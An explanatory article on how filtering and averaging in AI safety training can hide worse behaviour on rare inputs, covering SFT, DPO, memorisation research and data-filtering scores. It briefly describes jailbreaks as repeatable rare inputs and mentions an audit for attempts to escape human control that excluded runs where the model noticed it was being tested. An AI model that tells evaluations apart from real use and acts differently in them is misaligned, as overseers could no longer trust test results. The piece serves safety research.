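# When better average results hide worse rare-case behaviour in AI safety training

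## Averages, tails and the stages of safety training

A large language model is a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to what could come next. Safety training is the part of its development that makes it less likely to help with harmful requests, such as those involving weapons or fraud, while still answering harmless ones. Developers usually judge the result by an average, such as the share of harmful test requests that the model refuses. They also discard training examples that look like mistakes, or give them less weight. This often helps, because models learn wrong behaviour from wrong answers. But a correct example of a rare situation can look much like a mistake, and removing the few examples of that situation may make the model handle it worse even while its average improves. The tail is the small share of inputs, or of sampled answers, on which a model does worst.

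### Where examples drop out

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, which was 5.9 trillion tokens (word-pieces) for the open model that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents. Developers filter this text beforehand, mostly with simple rules, such as lists of web addresses or swear words, that catch a small amount of harmful content, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader filter, which removed near-duplicates, sexual material and personal data from the training text of Beam, a model whose parameters anyone may download. Filtering works against some unwanted capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though whether a passage is harmful depends on its context, and the many languages of the web and the cultural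 biases of content moderation make that harder to decide. The filter's errors may therefore be more common in languages and settings that are already scarce in the text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers by lowering a number called the loss. For one example, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. A target with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the mean loss over all examples, so a rare kind of example has little influence on the result. Safety examples are 1.6% of the SFT data for Beam's "safety teacher", a copy of the pretrained model that Reflection AI trained for safety and later merged with a copy trained for capabilities. If one language supplied 1% of those safety examples, it would account for one in 6,250 of the SFT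 examples. The recipe for Olmo 3 has similar proportions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million SFT examples for it, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, one of the safety sets.

To make the safety examples, Reflection AI gave a model the company's safety policy and a request, then sampled several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A second language model discarded candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. This is sensible quality control, but it filters prompts as well as answers. Suppose, for illustration, that each candidate answer to a difficult prompt has a 10% chance of passing. With four candidates, that prompt has a 34% chance of contributing any example to the training set, whereas an easy prompt almost always contributes one. Reflection AI partly remedied this by searching in each round for prompts that made the current model misbehave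 and adding the successful attacks to the next round's data.

The next stage for Beam was reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt and a judge rewards or penalises the answer. Reflection AI dropped the tasks that the model already handled reliably, to focus training on the unsolved ones. This is selection in the opposite direction, since it keeps the hard examples, but it still depends on how reliability is checked. A task that the model fails once in a thousand answers would pass a check of ten answers 99% of the time.

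Many pipelines train on preferences instead, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave it a loss that can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

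Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, *D* the set of such triples, and E the average over *D*. The ratio ρ(*y*) is π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) divided by π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*), where π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model produced by SFT. The positive number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

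In DPO, the margin measures how far training has shifted probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to 3.05 at −3. The gradient, which determines how far each pair moves the model, is weighted by σ(−margin), which is 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Plain DPO therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. This is a problem when someone has swapped the two answers by accident, but the extra weight is also how the model learns pairs that are correct and unusual.

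The choice of prompts that supply pairs matters just as much. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, the model samples three answers to each harmful prompt, and the prompt yields a pair if the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe answer. If every answer is either a refusal or unsafe, and a share *p* is unsafe, the chance of a pair is 3*p*(1 − *p*). That is 75% when *p* is one half, 14% when the model fails 95% of the time, and 0.3% when it fails once in a thousand. Prompts that the model almost always or almost never fails on therefore mostly disappear from this stage, including the ones it handles worst, although the earlier SFT stage may have covered them.

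Customers who fine-tune a finished model on their own data may add another round of filtering, because even harmless-looking data can weaken the model's refusals. In its experiments, *DataShield* (2026) ranks 10,000 examples by their estimated risk of degrading safety and drops the top 20%. This fraction is fixed, although the need for filtering varies by model. Training on one complete public dataset severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but did no obvious damage to that of Llama 3.

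Release tests, the last stage, also exclude some runs. When Reflection AI audited Beam for attempts to escape human control, it left out runs in which the judge flagged the model as having noticed the test, and runs that never reached the decision being tested. There are good reasons for both exclusions, but the published rate describes only the remaining runs.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on the same 1,000 harmful prompts. Model A gives a harmful answer to each prompt 2% of the time. Model B does so 0.1% of the time on 990 of the prompts and 60% of the time on the other ten. The mean failure rate is 2% for A and 0.7% for B. By this measure, replacing A with B would cut failures by almost two thirds.

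A quantile is the value below which a given share of results falls. Strictly, the 99th percentile is the smallest value that at least 99% of the results do not exceed. For B that is 0.1%, because exactly 990 of the 1,000 prompts lie at that level. So even a percentile that sounds strict can miss the problem completely: it marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how bad things are beyond that point. (A chance constraint, a training rule that caps the probability of exceeding some threshold, limits a quantile and shares this blindness.)

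Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst given fraction of cases. With *n* failure rates sorted from the worst down, *r*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ *r<sub>n</sub>*, and α*n* a whole number,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} r_i$$

| Failure rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all prompts | 2% | 0.7% |
| 99th percentile | 2% | 0.1% |
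| CVaR, worst 5% of prompts | 2% | 12.1% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of prompts | 2% | 60% |

Model B scores worse than A for any fraction below about 31%, and better above it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply the same measure to rewards. Low rewards are bad, so they average over the lower end. They use this measure because a limit on expected harm lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, as happens in the first row of the table.

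Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any class or subgroup of the test items. Computing it requires no sorting, but the result depends on how the items are grouped. If B's ten bad prompts form their own group, worst-group accuracy is 40%. If all ten are in a group of 100, it is 93.9%. If they are spread evenly across ten groups of 100, one in each, every group scores 99.3%, the same as the overall average.

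Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on average across fifteen categories of harm, and its worst category was biological weapons, at 83.3%. Muse Glimmer, another open model that Reflection AI tested, averaged only 85.7% over the same categories but reached 87.4% on biological weapons. Its worst category was adult sexual content, at 71.4%. Beam therefore ranks higher on both the average and the worst-group figure, but someone worried mainly about pandemics would rank Muse Glimmer higher.

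An average also depends on which cases are in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on conversations chosen because OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling them well. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Readers can learn more about the tail from a mean over deliberately hard cases like these than from a percentile over easy ones.

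### Three kinds of tail

Some requests are rare in the training data, such as those from a specialised field or those written in a dialect or a language with little text online. They can still be ordinary for the people who make them, as an Amharic prompt is for someone who writes in Amharic. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review evidence that larger models have improved on average while still failing on such inputs, and they cite work in which models were more likely to produce unsafe content in low-resource languages.

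A common input can also get a rare output. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The failure rates in the two-model example are elicitation probabilities. Asking each question once reveals little about them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that models which looked safe when sampled once per prompt gave harmful answers to many more prompts when sampled repeatedly.

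Even a small probability of harm matters when a model receives many queries. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or 63%, since some days have none and others have two or more. Over a week, the chance is 99.9%. But a test of a thousand queries would find no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time. At a billion queries a day, the same model would produce about a thousand harmful outputs.

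People deliberately look for some rare inputs. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, and it may be a string of text that no ordinary user would ever type. Its frequency in a sample of normal traffic is effectively zero, but an attacker can make it as frequent as they like by sending it again or posting it where others will copy it. Frequency in normal use is therefore a poor guide to the risk of such an input.

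Which of the two invented models is safer depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who picks prompts at random needs about 50 attempts on average to get a harmful answer from A and about 143 from B, so B is safer against that attacker. Someone who knows B's ten weak prompts needs fewer than two attempts. B is safer only while those ten prompts remain unknown, and people share jailbreaks. In one of its tests of adaptive attackers, OpenAI therefore counts a defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* of the attacker's attempts, which is much closer to measuring a worst case than a mean.

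The three tails overlap in practice. An attacker may translate a request into a rare language and then resubmit it until the model produces a rare output. But the tails still need different fixes. More Amharic training examples would help with the first tail and might do nothing about a string of nonsense characters that gets past the model's safety training in English.

### Two meanings of "robust"

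Papers on these subjects use "robust" in two senses, and readers who confuse them will misread much of the evidence. In robust statistics, a method is robust if bad data cannot throw it far off. It limits the influence of outliers, the examples that are far from the rest by some measure. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a method is robust if it performs well under the worst of a range of conditions it may meet later. The terms are easy to confuse because, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the statistician Peter Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 in the first sense, for decisions in the presence of outliers.

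*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two approaches by when the problem arises. Robust statistics assumes that errors got into the data before training. The model is fitted to a cleaner version of the data that stays close to the observed one, which amounts to minimising the loss over both models and plausible corrections of the data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes that the problem arises after training, when the model is used under different conditions. It minimises the maximum loss over shifted versions of the data.

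Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 990 training examples and 5 on the other ten. A change to the model would lower the loss on the ten to 1 but raise it on the others to 0.12. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that guards against a shift towards the worst 1% would favour the change, because the loss it minimises falls from 5 to 1. A robust-statistics method that may discard 1% of the data would drop the ten examples and reject the change, because the loss on the rest rises from 0.1 to 0.12. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes DRO as taking a worst-case view, which emphasises large losses, and robust statistics as taking an optimistic view, which suppresses them.

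*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) combines both approaches in a single training objective, with one adjustable number that either increases or reduces the influence of high-loss examples. The right setting depends on whether the ten examples are corrupted or rare but valid, which can't be determined from their loss, since it is 5 in both cases. If they are corrupted, meaning that their labels or answers are wrong, a model that fits them has learned errors. If they are rare but valid, they may be the only training the model gets for those cases.

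## Why rare valid examples are mistaken for errors

Outlier removal, loss truncation, noise-robust losses such as generalized cross-entropy, and pruning hard examples all use the loss or a similar measure of misfit to decide which examples should count for less. An example can fit poorly because its answer is wrong or because its answer is unfamiliar, so these methods tend to reduce the influence of rare valid examples along with corrupted ones.

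### What a model learns first

Each training step adds up the gradients of many examples. If thousands of examples share a pattern, their gradients point in nearly the same direction, so the model learns the pattern quickly. An unusual example has few others to reinforce it, and the common pattern may pull the model the wrong way. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares this with English verbs. Children who have learned the "-ed" rule say "goed" for a while before they settle on "went", which looks like an error to anyone who knows only the rule.

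They measured the effect in image classifiers. Their consistency score for an image is the chance that a model trained without that image still labels it correctly, averaged over training sets of different sizes. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photos in ten classes, they trained 2,000 models at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. Models learned the groups of photos with high scores first and those with low scores last. The lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100 were a mixture of probably mislabelled images, ambiguous images, and correctly labelled but atypical ones, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle.

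High loss and large gradients occur together because both grow as the target's probability *p* falls. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the target has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. Neither the loss nor the gradient depends on whether the target is correct.

Late learning does not reliably distinguish mislabelled examples from rare valid ones. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which every class contained five kinds of image, with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 examples. The model tended to learn the rarer kinds later, even though every label was correct. In another experiment, they gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, and the model learned many of these at the same time as correctly labelled ones.

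Such scores are still useful. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then flagged the 12,500 images that the model was slowest to learn. More than 95% of the flagged images were ones they had corrupted, but up to about 600 were untouched. Those 600 are a small share of the dataset, but they could include every example of some rare kind.

### A subpopulation that appears once

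Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that there is a limit to how well a better score could separate rare valid examples from errors, at least when the learner has only the training data.

His argument treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photos of birds, for example, divide by species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, which is what "long-tailed" means. Feldman assumes that a model cannot label a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one example of it. In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. To get such an example right, the model has to memorise its label, in the following sense:

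$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means the model labels example *i* correctly only because it trained on that example.

How much a model gains from memorising the only training example of a subpopulation depends on how common that subpopulation is. Suppose the training set has *n* examples. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all inputs, memorising its one example lets the model handle that 1/*n* of future inputs. If it makes up 1/*n*², the model will probably never receive another input from it, so memorising gains almost nothing. Either kind can appear once in the training set, and one appearance is not enough to tell them apart.

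A two-frequency example from Feldman's paper illustrates this. Half of all inputs come from 5,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each, and the other half come from 50 million subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100 million each. In a random training set of 10,000 examples, about 1,840 subpopulations of the first kind and about 5,000 of the second will appear exactly once. Only the first kind are worth memorising, and they make up 27% of these one-off examples. A learner that ignores all one-off examples because most are useless also loses the 1,840 useful ones, whose subpopulations cover 18% of future inputs. Memorising everything is better, since the useless labels do no harm in this model.

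For the general case, let α be the frequency of a subpopulation, drawn from whatever distribution of frequencies the data has. The expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

because α(1 − α)<sup>*n*−1</sup> is proportional to the chance of appearing once. Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ<sub>1</sub> for every one-off example it gets wrong. As an illustration he used Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ<sub>1</sub> is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. A learner that guesses among ten classes gets 90% of these wrong, so it loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7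 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner would have an error of about 15%.

Memorising one-off examples can be the best choice even when many labels are wrong. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, with the errors spread evenly across the other nine classes. If nothing else in the data helps to classify a one-off example, its label has a 0.8 probability of being right, while each alternative has a probability of about 0.02. Memorising the label is therefore the best choice, although one time in five it means memorising an error. When a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, many correctly labelled neighbours contradict its label, and memorising it can do harm. Errors are therefore harder to find among rare inputs than among common ones.

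Limiting memorisation also lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman compared two groups, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000, each containing 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Capping a learner's memorisation score at one half lowers its accuracy by about 1.5 points on the larger group and 3.5 on the smaller one.

Feldman's argument applies to safety training only if a substantial share of inputs have frequencies near 1/*n*. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring examples that appear only once adds almost no error. The argument also requires that the correct labels for these examples can't be inferred from the rest of the data, and a language model may be able to infer more of them than an image classifier trained from scratch. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help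 with fraud in English may refuse them in Amharic without having seen any Amharic examples. This transfer is probably incomplete, since Badhe and colleagues' review cites higher rates of unsafe output in low-resource languages, but Feldman's percentages still should not be read as estimates for refusals. Finally, Feldman's learner has no outside knowledge, whereas a person who reads Amharic can see that a lone Amharic example is correct.

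### What happened when researchers removed the examples

The theory predicts that models memorise many examples, and that removing them hurts accuracy on similar inputs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested both predictions on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 training images, so each image was in the training data for about 2,800 models and absent for about 1,200. An image's estimated memorisation is the difference in how often the two groups labelled it correctly. The same comparison on a test image estimates the training image's influence on that test image. The same 4,000 models therefore provide all the estimates, whereas measuring memorisation directly, by retraining many times without each image in turn, would take millions of runs.

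On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they used 2,000 models. About 32% of the training images had memorisation estimates of 0.3 or more. The highly memorised images looked like a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. As a group, the memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random ones, even though some were mislabelled.

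Another experiment by Feldman and Zhang shows which images such a loss affects. In CIFAR-100, they looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where accuracy on the test image depended heavily on the training image. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 depended strongly on just one training image. They then retrained without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set.

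| Test images | Accuracy, full training set | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |
| The other 9,112 (calculated from the rows above) | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Almost all of the loss fell on 888 test images, fewer than a tenth of the total. This is partly because Feldman and Zhang chose those images for their dependence on the removed ones, but that doesn't explain why the other test images were affected so little. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, which account for nearly all of the strongest influences, though more than 80% of the influences were weaker. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, the same search found only 35 pairs of a training image and a test image it influenced, which also fits the theory.

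*Memorization* may be the wrong word for what Feldman and Zhang measured. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares their score on CIFAR-100 with a measure based on how well a network can predict random labels attached to the images, and finds no correlation. It concludes that their score directly measures generalization, meaning how well the rest of the data predicts an example. This dispute is about what to call the score and does not affect the drop from 72% to 45%.

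Removing rare examples could also harm a model's performance on cases that don't closely resemble them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Whether removing low-scoring examples hurts overall depends on how many errors the dataset contains. Jiang and colleagues removed the images with the lowest consistency scores from SVHN, a set of house-number digits photographed from the street. Accuracy rose at first, then fell once they had removed about 10,000 images. They explain this by saying that mislabelled images are at the very bottom of the ranking and correct but rare ones are just above them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing the lowest-ranked images was no better than removing random ones.

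This suggests that the natural way to tune such a filter, choosing the cut-off with the best average accuracy, can discard rare valid examples. Average accuracy peaks where the gain from removing a few more errors equals the loss from removing a few more useful examples. If errors and rare valid examples overlap in the ranking, the filter has already discarded some of the valid ones by that point, and gains elsewhere have offset the loss in the average.

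These removal experiments all used image classifiers, so applying their results to refusals is an inference. There is some evidence that language models treat rare text similarly. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that a small model memorised documents more when they contained more rare words. The training text was supposed to be English, but the documents with the rarest words, all of which the model memorised, contained Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew or Greek. This matches the first half of the theory, that models memorise rare examples, but it doesn't show what the model would have lost without those documents.

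### Rare classes among wrong labels

A common way to clean data, small-loss selection, is to train a model for a while, keep the examples with small losses and treat the rest as mislabelled. This works well when all classes are about the same size, but Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, found that it fails when some classes are rare. Early in training, the model learns the common (head) classes and tends to assign images from the rare (tail) classes to them. A correct label on a tail image therefore gets a high loss, just as a wrong label would. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification*, found that the losses of mislabelled images and correctly labelled tail images overlapped heavily on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 20% of the labels were altered and the largest class was a hundred times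 the size of the smallest.

Mislabelled images from large classes can also outnumber the correctly labelled images in a rare class, a problem that Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call tail inseparability in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, the largest with 5,000 images and the smallest with 50, and a fifth of the images in each class are mislabelled, spread evenly across the other nine. The smallest class keeps 40 correctly labelled images but gains about 111 wrong ones from the largest class alone. The model then has more evidence for the wrong idea of the smallest class than for the right one, even though images from every class are mislabelled at the same rate.

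The equivalent in safety data would be a small set of requests in one language or field, mixed with a larger number of misfiled or badly judged examples. Nobody in this line of work has measured that case, but the same arithmetic applies whenever groups differ in size and errors move examples between them.

To avoid comparing rare classes with common ones, Wei and colleagues judge each class separately. They average the model's internal representations of the images in a class, measure how far each image is from that average, and set a cut-off for each class. The method still works least well for classes with few images. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels wrong, a correctly labelled image was closer to the class average than a mislabelled one 95% of the time in classes with more than 100 images, and 83% of the time in classes with fewer than 20. With half the labels wrong, the figures were 92%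 and 74%.

The effect on the final classifier was similar. In the test with half the labels wrong, Wei and colleagues' method of replacing suspect labels raised overall accuracy from 14.2% to 19.6%. In classes with fewer than 20 images, accuracy rose from 0.04% to 1.7%, or to 6.2% with extra weight on rare classes. The method improved both figures, but overall accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on the rarest classes. Wei and colleagues also caution that their detector assumes every class contains a clean cluster and a noisy one, so it may flag some examples even when every label is right.

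### Signals that separate errors better

Maini and colleagues looked for better evidence than a single loss. They split the training data randomly in half, trained a model on the first half until it got every example right, and then continued training on the second half alone. They recorded when the model forgot each example from the first half, and found that it forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time ranked a mislabelled image as more suspect than a correct one 94% of the time. Measures taken during the first round of training did so between 58% and 90% of the time. Removing the examples that the model forgot first could improve the classifier, while removing those it learned last made it worse. In a test on film reviews, the sentences that the language model BERT forgot soonest were all mislabelled, such as "Lacks depth"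 marked as positive.

This result is compatible with Feldman's. In the second half of the data, many correctly labelled examples contradict a mislabelled image of a common kind, so the model unlearns it. Nothing in that half contradicts a rare valid example, so the model forgets it only gradually. The method should therefore do well on errors in common subpopulations, which Feldman's argument allows. Nothing would contradict an error on a one-off example either, so the model might keep it as long as it keeps a valid one. Maini and colleagues made their errors by flipping labels at random, so most of them are in common images.

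In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels, during training on medical images. In one comparison, a harmless mole mislabelled as melanoma and a hard but correctly labelled mole had almost identical entropy curves throughout training. Comparing the model's predictions with the labels separated such cases, because the two disagreed almost throughout training for mislabelled images but agreed some of the time for hard, correctly labelled ones. Fang and colleagues instead used the model's predictions on heavily distorted copies of an image, which were less stable for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled tail images.

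These methods reduce the problem but require extra training or extra passes over the data. They still depend on the model learning something about the rare kind during training. If the model never predicts the correct label for a rare example, the lack of agreement between prediction and label will count against that example as it would against an error. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out that useful rare examples differ from useless ones by improving predictions on some test input. Detecting that difference requires test inputs of the same rare kind.

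### When an average hides the damage

Suppose a rare group makes up a share *r* of the test items. A change to training raises the group's error rate by *R* and lowers everyone else's by *C*. The average error improves if the gain outweighs the loss:

$$(1-r)\,C > r\,R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r < \frac{C}{C+R}$$

Suppose the common error falls from 5% to 4%, the rare error rises from 30% to 80%, and the share of rare cases, *r*, is 1%. The average error before the change is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 30%, or 5.25%. Afterwards it is 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 80%, or 4.76%. The average has improved by about half a percentage point, while the model has gone from handling most of the rare cases to failing most of them. The average error would stay the same if *r* were 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. If *r* were higher, the average error would rise and the damage would be visible.

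If the error rate on rare cases rose from 30% to 100%, the break-even share would be 1/71, or about 1.4%. Any group smaller than that could lose all its protection while the average still improved.

In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, the affected group was bigger. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points on 888 images, which made up 8.9% of the test set. Accuracy on the other images would have had to rise by 2.6 points to keep the average unchanged. It fell slightly instead, so the loss was visible in the average. In a dataset with more wrong labels, such as SVHN, removing errors might have produced some or all of that gain.

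The share *r* in the formula is the group's share of the test, which may differ from its share of real use. The model in the worked example can look better or worse depending only on that number:

| Share of rare inputs | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| 0%: the test omits the group | 5% | 4% |
| 1% | 5.25% | 4.76% |
| About 2%: break-even | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 11.6% |
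| 100%: an attacker uses nothing else | 30% | 80% |

A test that omits the rare cases can show an improvement even if behaviour on those cases got worse. The omission can be accidental. If rare cases make up 1% of inputs, a random test of 100 prompts contains none of them 37% of the time. If the people who clean the training data apply the same filter to the test data, they may also remove the rare cases from both.

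An attacker who knows the weak inputs can use only those. If the errors are harmful answers and each attempt is independent, the attacker needed an average of 3.3 attempts to get a harmful answer before the change and needs 1.25 after it.

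## Removing outliers from the training data

The most direct way to deal with a suspicious training example is to delete it before training. A filter scores every example and drops those beyond a cut-off. Rare valid examples and corrupted ones both tend to fit poorly, so the effect on rare-case behaviour depends on what the score measures and where the cut-off lies.

### What the scores measure

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *T* tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>T</sub>*, it is

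$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

so its logarithm is the average loss per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 0.01, the perplexity is 100. Garbled web text scores high, but so does anything the scoring model has seen little of, such as a dialect or a list of chemical names. The cut-off is often a percentile.

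A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples, and it scores each document by the probability that it belongs to some unwanted kind, such as toxic text. The developer chooses a threshold and removes the documents that score above it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing documents with a toxicity score above 0.95 left 99.1% of the Pile, a large public text collection, and lowering the threshold to 0.7 left 90.8%. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the best F1 score on held-out text. F1 combines precision, the share of the removed text that was unwanted, with recall, the share of the unwanted text that the filter removed. It counts every mistake equally, so wrongly removing a hundred documents lowers it by the same amount whether they come from all over the web or from a single dialect.

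Self-influence measures how much one training step on an example would lower the loss on that same example. A step with learning rate η on example *z* moves the model's parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(*z*), where ∇ℓ(*z*) is the gradient of the loss. To a first approximation, the loss on any other example falls by η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. For *z* itself this gives

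$$\ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta') \approx \eta\,\lVert \nabla \ell(z) \rVert^2$$

and the squared length of the gradient is the self-influence. A high value suggests that the model could not have learned the example from the rest of the data, which may be true of a rare valid example as well as of an error.

In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested the ranking's stability by training the same model twice with different starting weights, batch sizes and data orders. On a question-answering dataset, the two runs agreed on 78% to 88% of the top tenth, depending on the version of the score. On Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of translations from the web, they agreed on only 41% to 65%. Chance therefore partly determines which Paracrawl examples such a filter deletes.

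The remaining scores compare each example with known unsafe ones instead of with the rest of the dataset. One way is to compare gradients. If the gradient of a harmless-looking example points the same way as that of a harmful answer, training on the example also makes the harmful answer more likely. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this practical for large datasets by compressing the gradients and computing them only for the last four blocks of the network. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight GPUs.

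Other filters compare internal representations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the model produces as it processes a text. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, call their method LARF. They begin by finding the layer that matters most for refusals. To do so, they make each layer slightly stronger or weaker and count how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests (about how to "kill time", for instance) the model then refuses. At the chosen layer, they average the representations of 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and do the same for the requests paired with harmful answers. An example with representation *r* then gets the score

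$$\text{score}(r) = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where *r*<sub>unsafe</sub> and *r*<sub>safe</sub> are the two averages and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. *DataShield* is similar. It takes the direction that leads from the average refusal to the average harmful answer, and estimates how far a training answer would pull the model along it.

All three of these filters drop the top 20% of examples. LARF's developers took this fraction from an earlier filter called SEAL, and DataShield's developers took it from SEAL and LARF, so 20% is a convention rather than a measured optimum.

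The scores also flag different kinds of examples as suspicious. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, ranked two public datasets by self-influence, and more than 90% of the top examples had very short answers. LARF tends to select long ones. Its top 1,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset had answers of about 330 to 350 tokens, against an average of 138, and over half were point-by-point lists. DataShield ranks brainstorming and open-ended questions as risky, and classification and information extraction as safe. The examples removed by Reddy and colleagues' filter included records of failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems. Few of these are errors in the ordinary sense, and a developer who reads the deleted examples may find nothing wrong with most of them.

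### One cut-off or one for each domain

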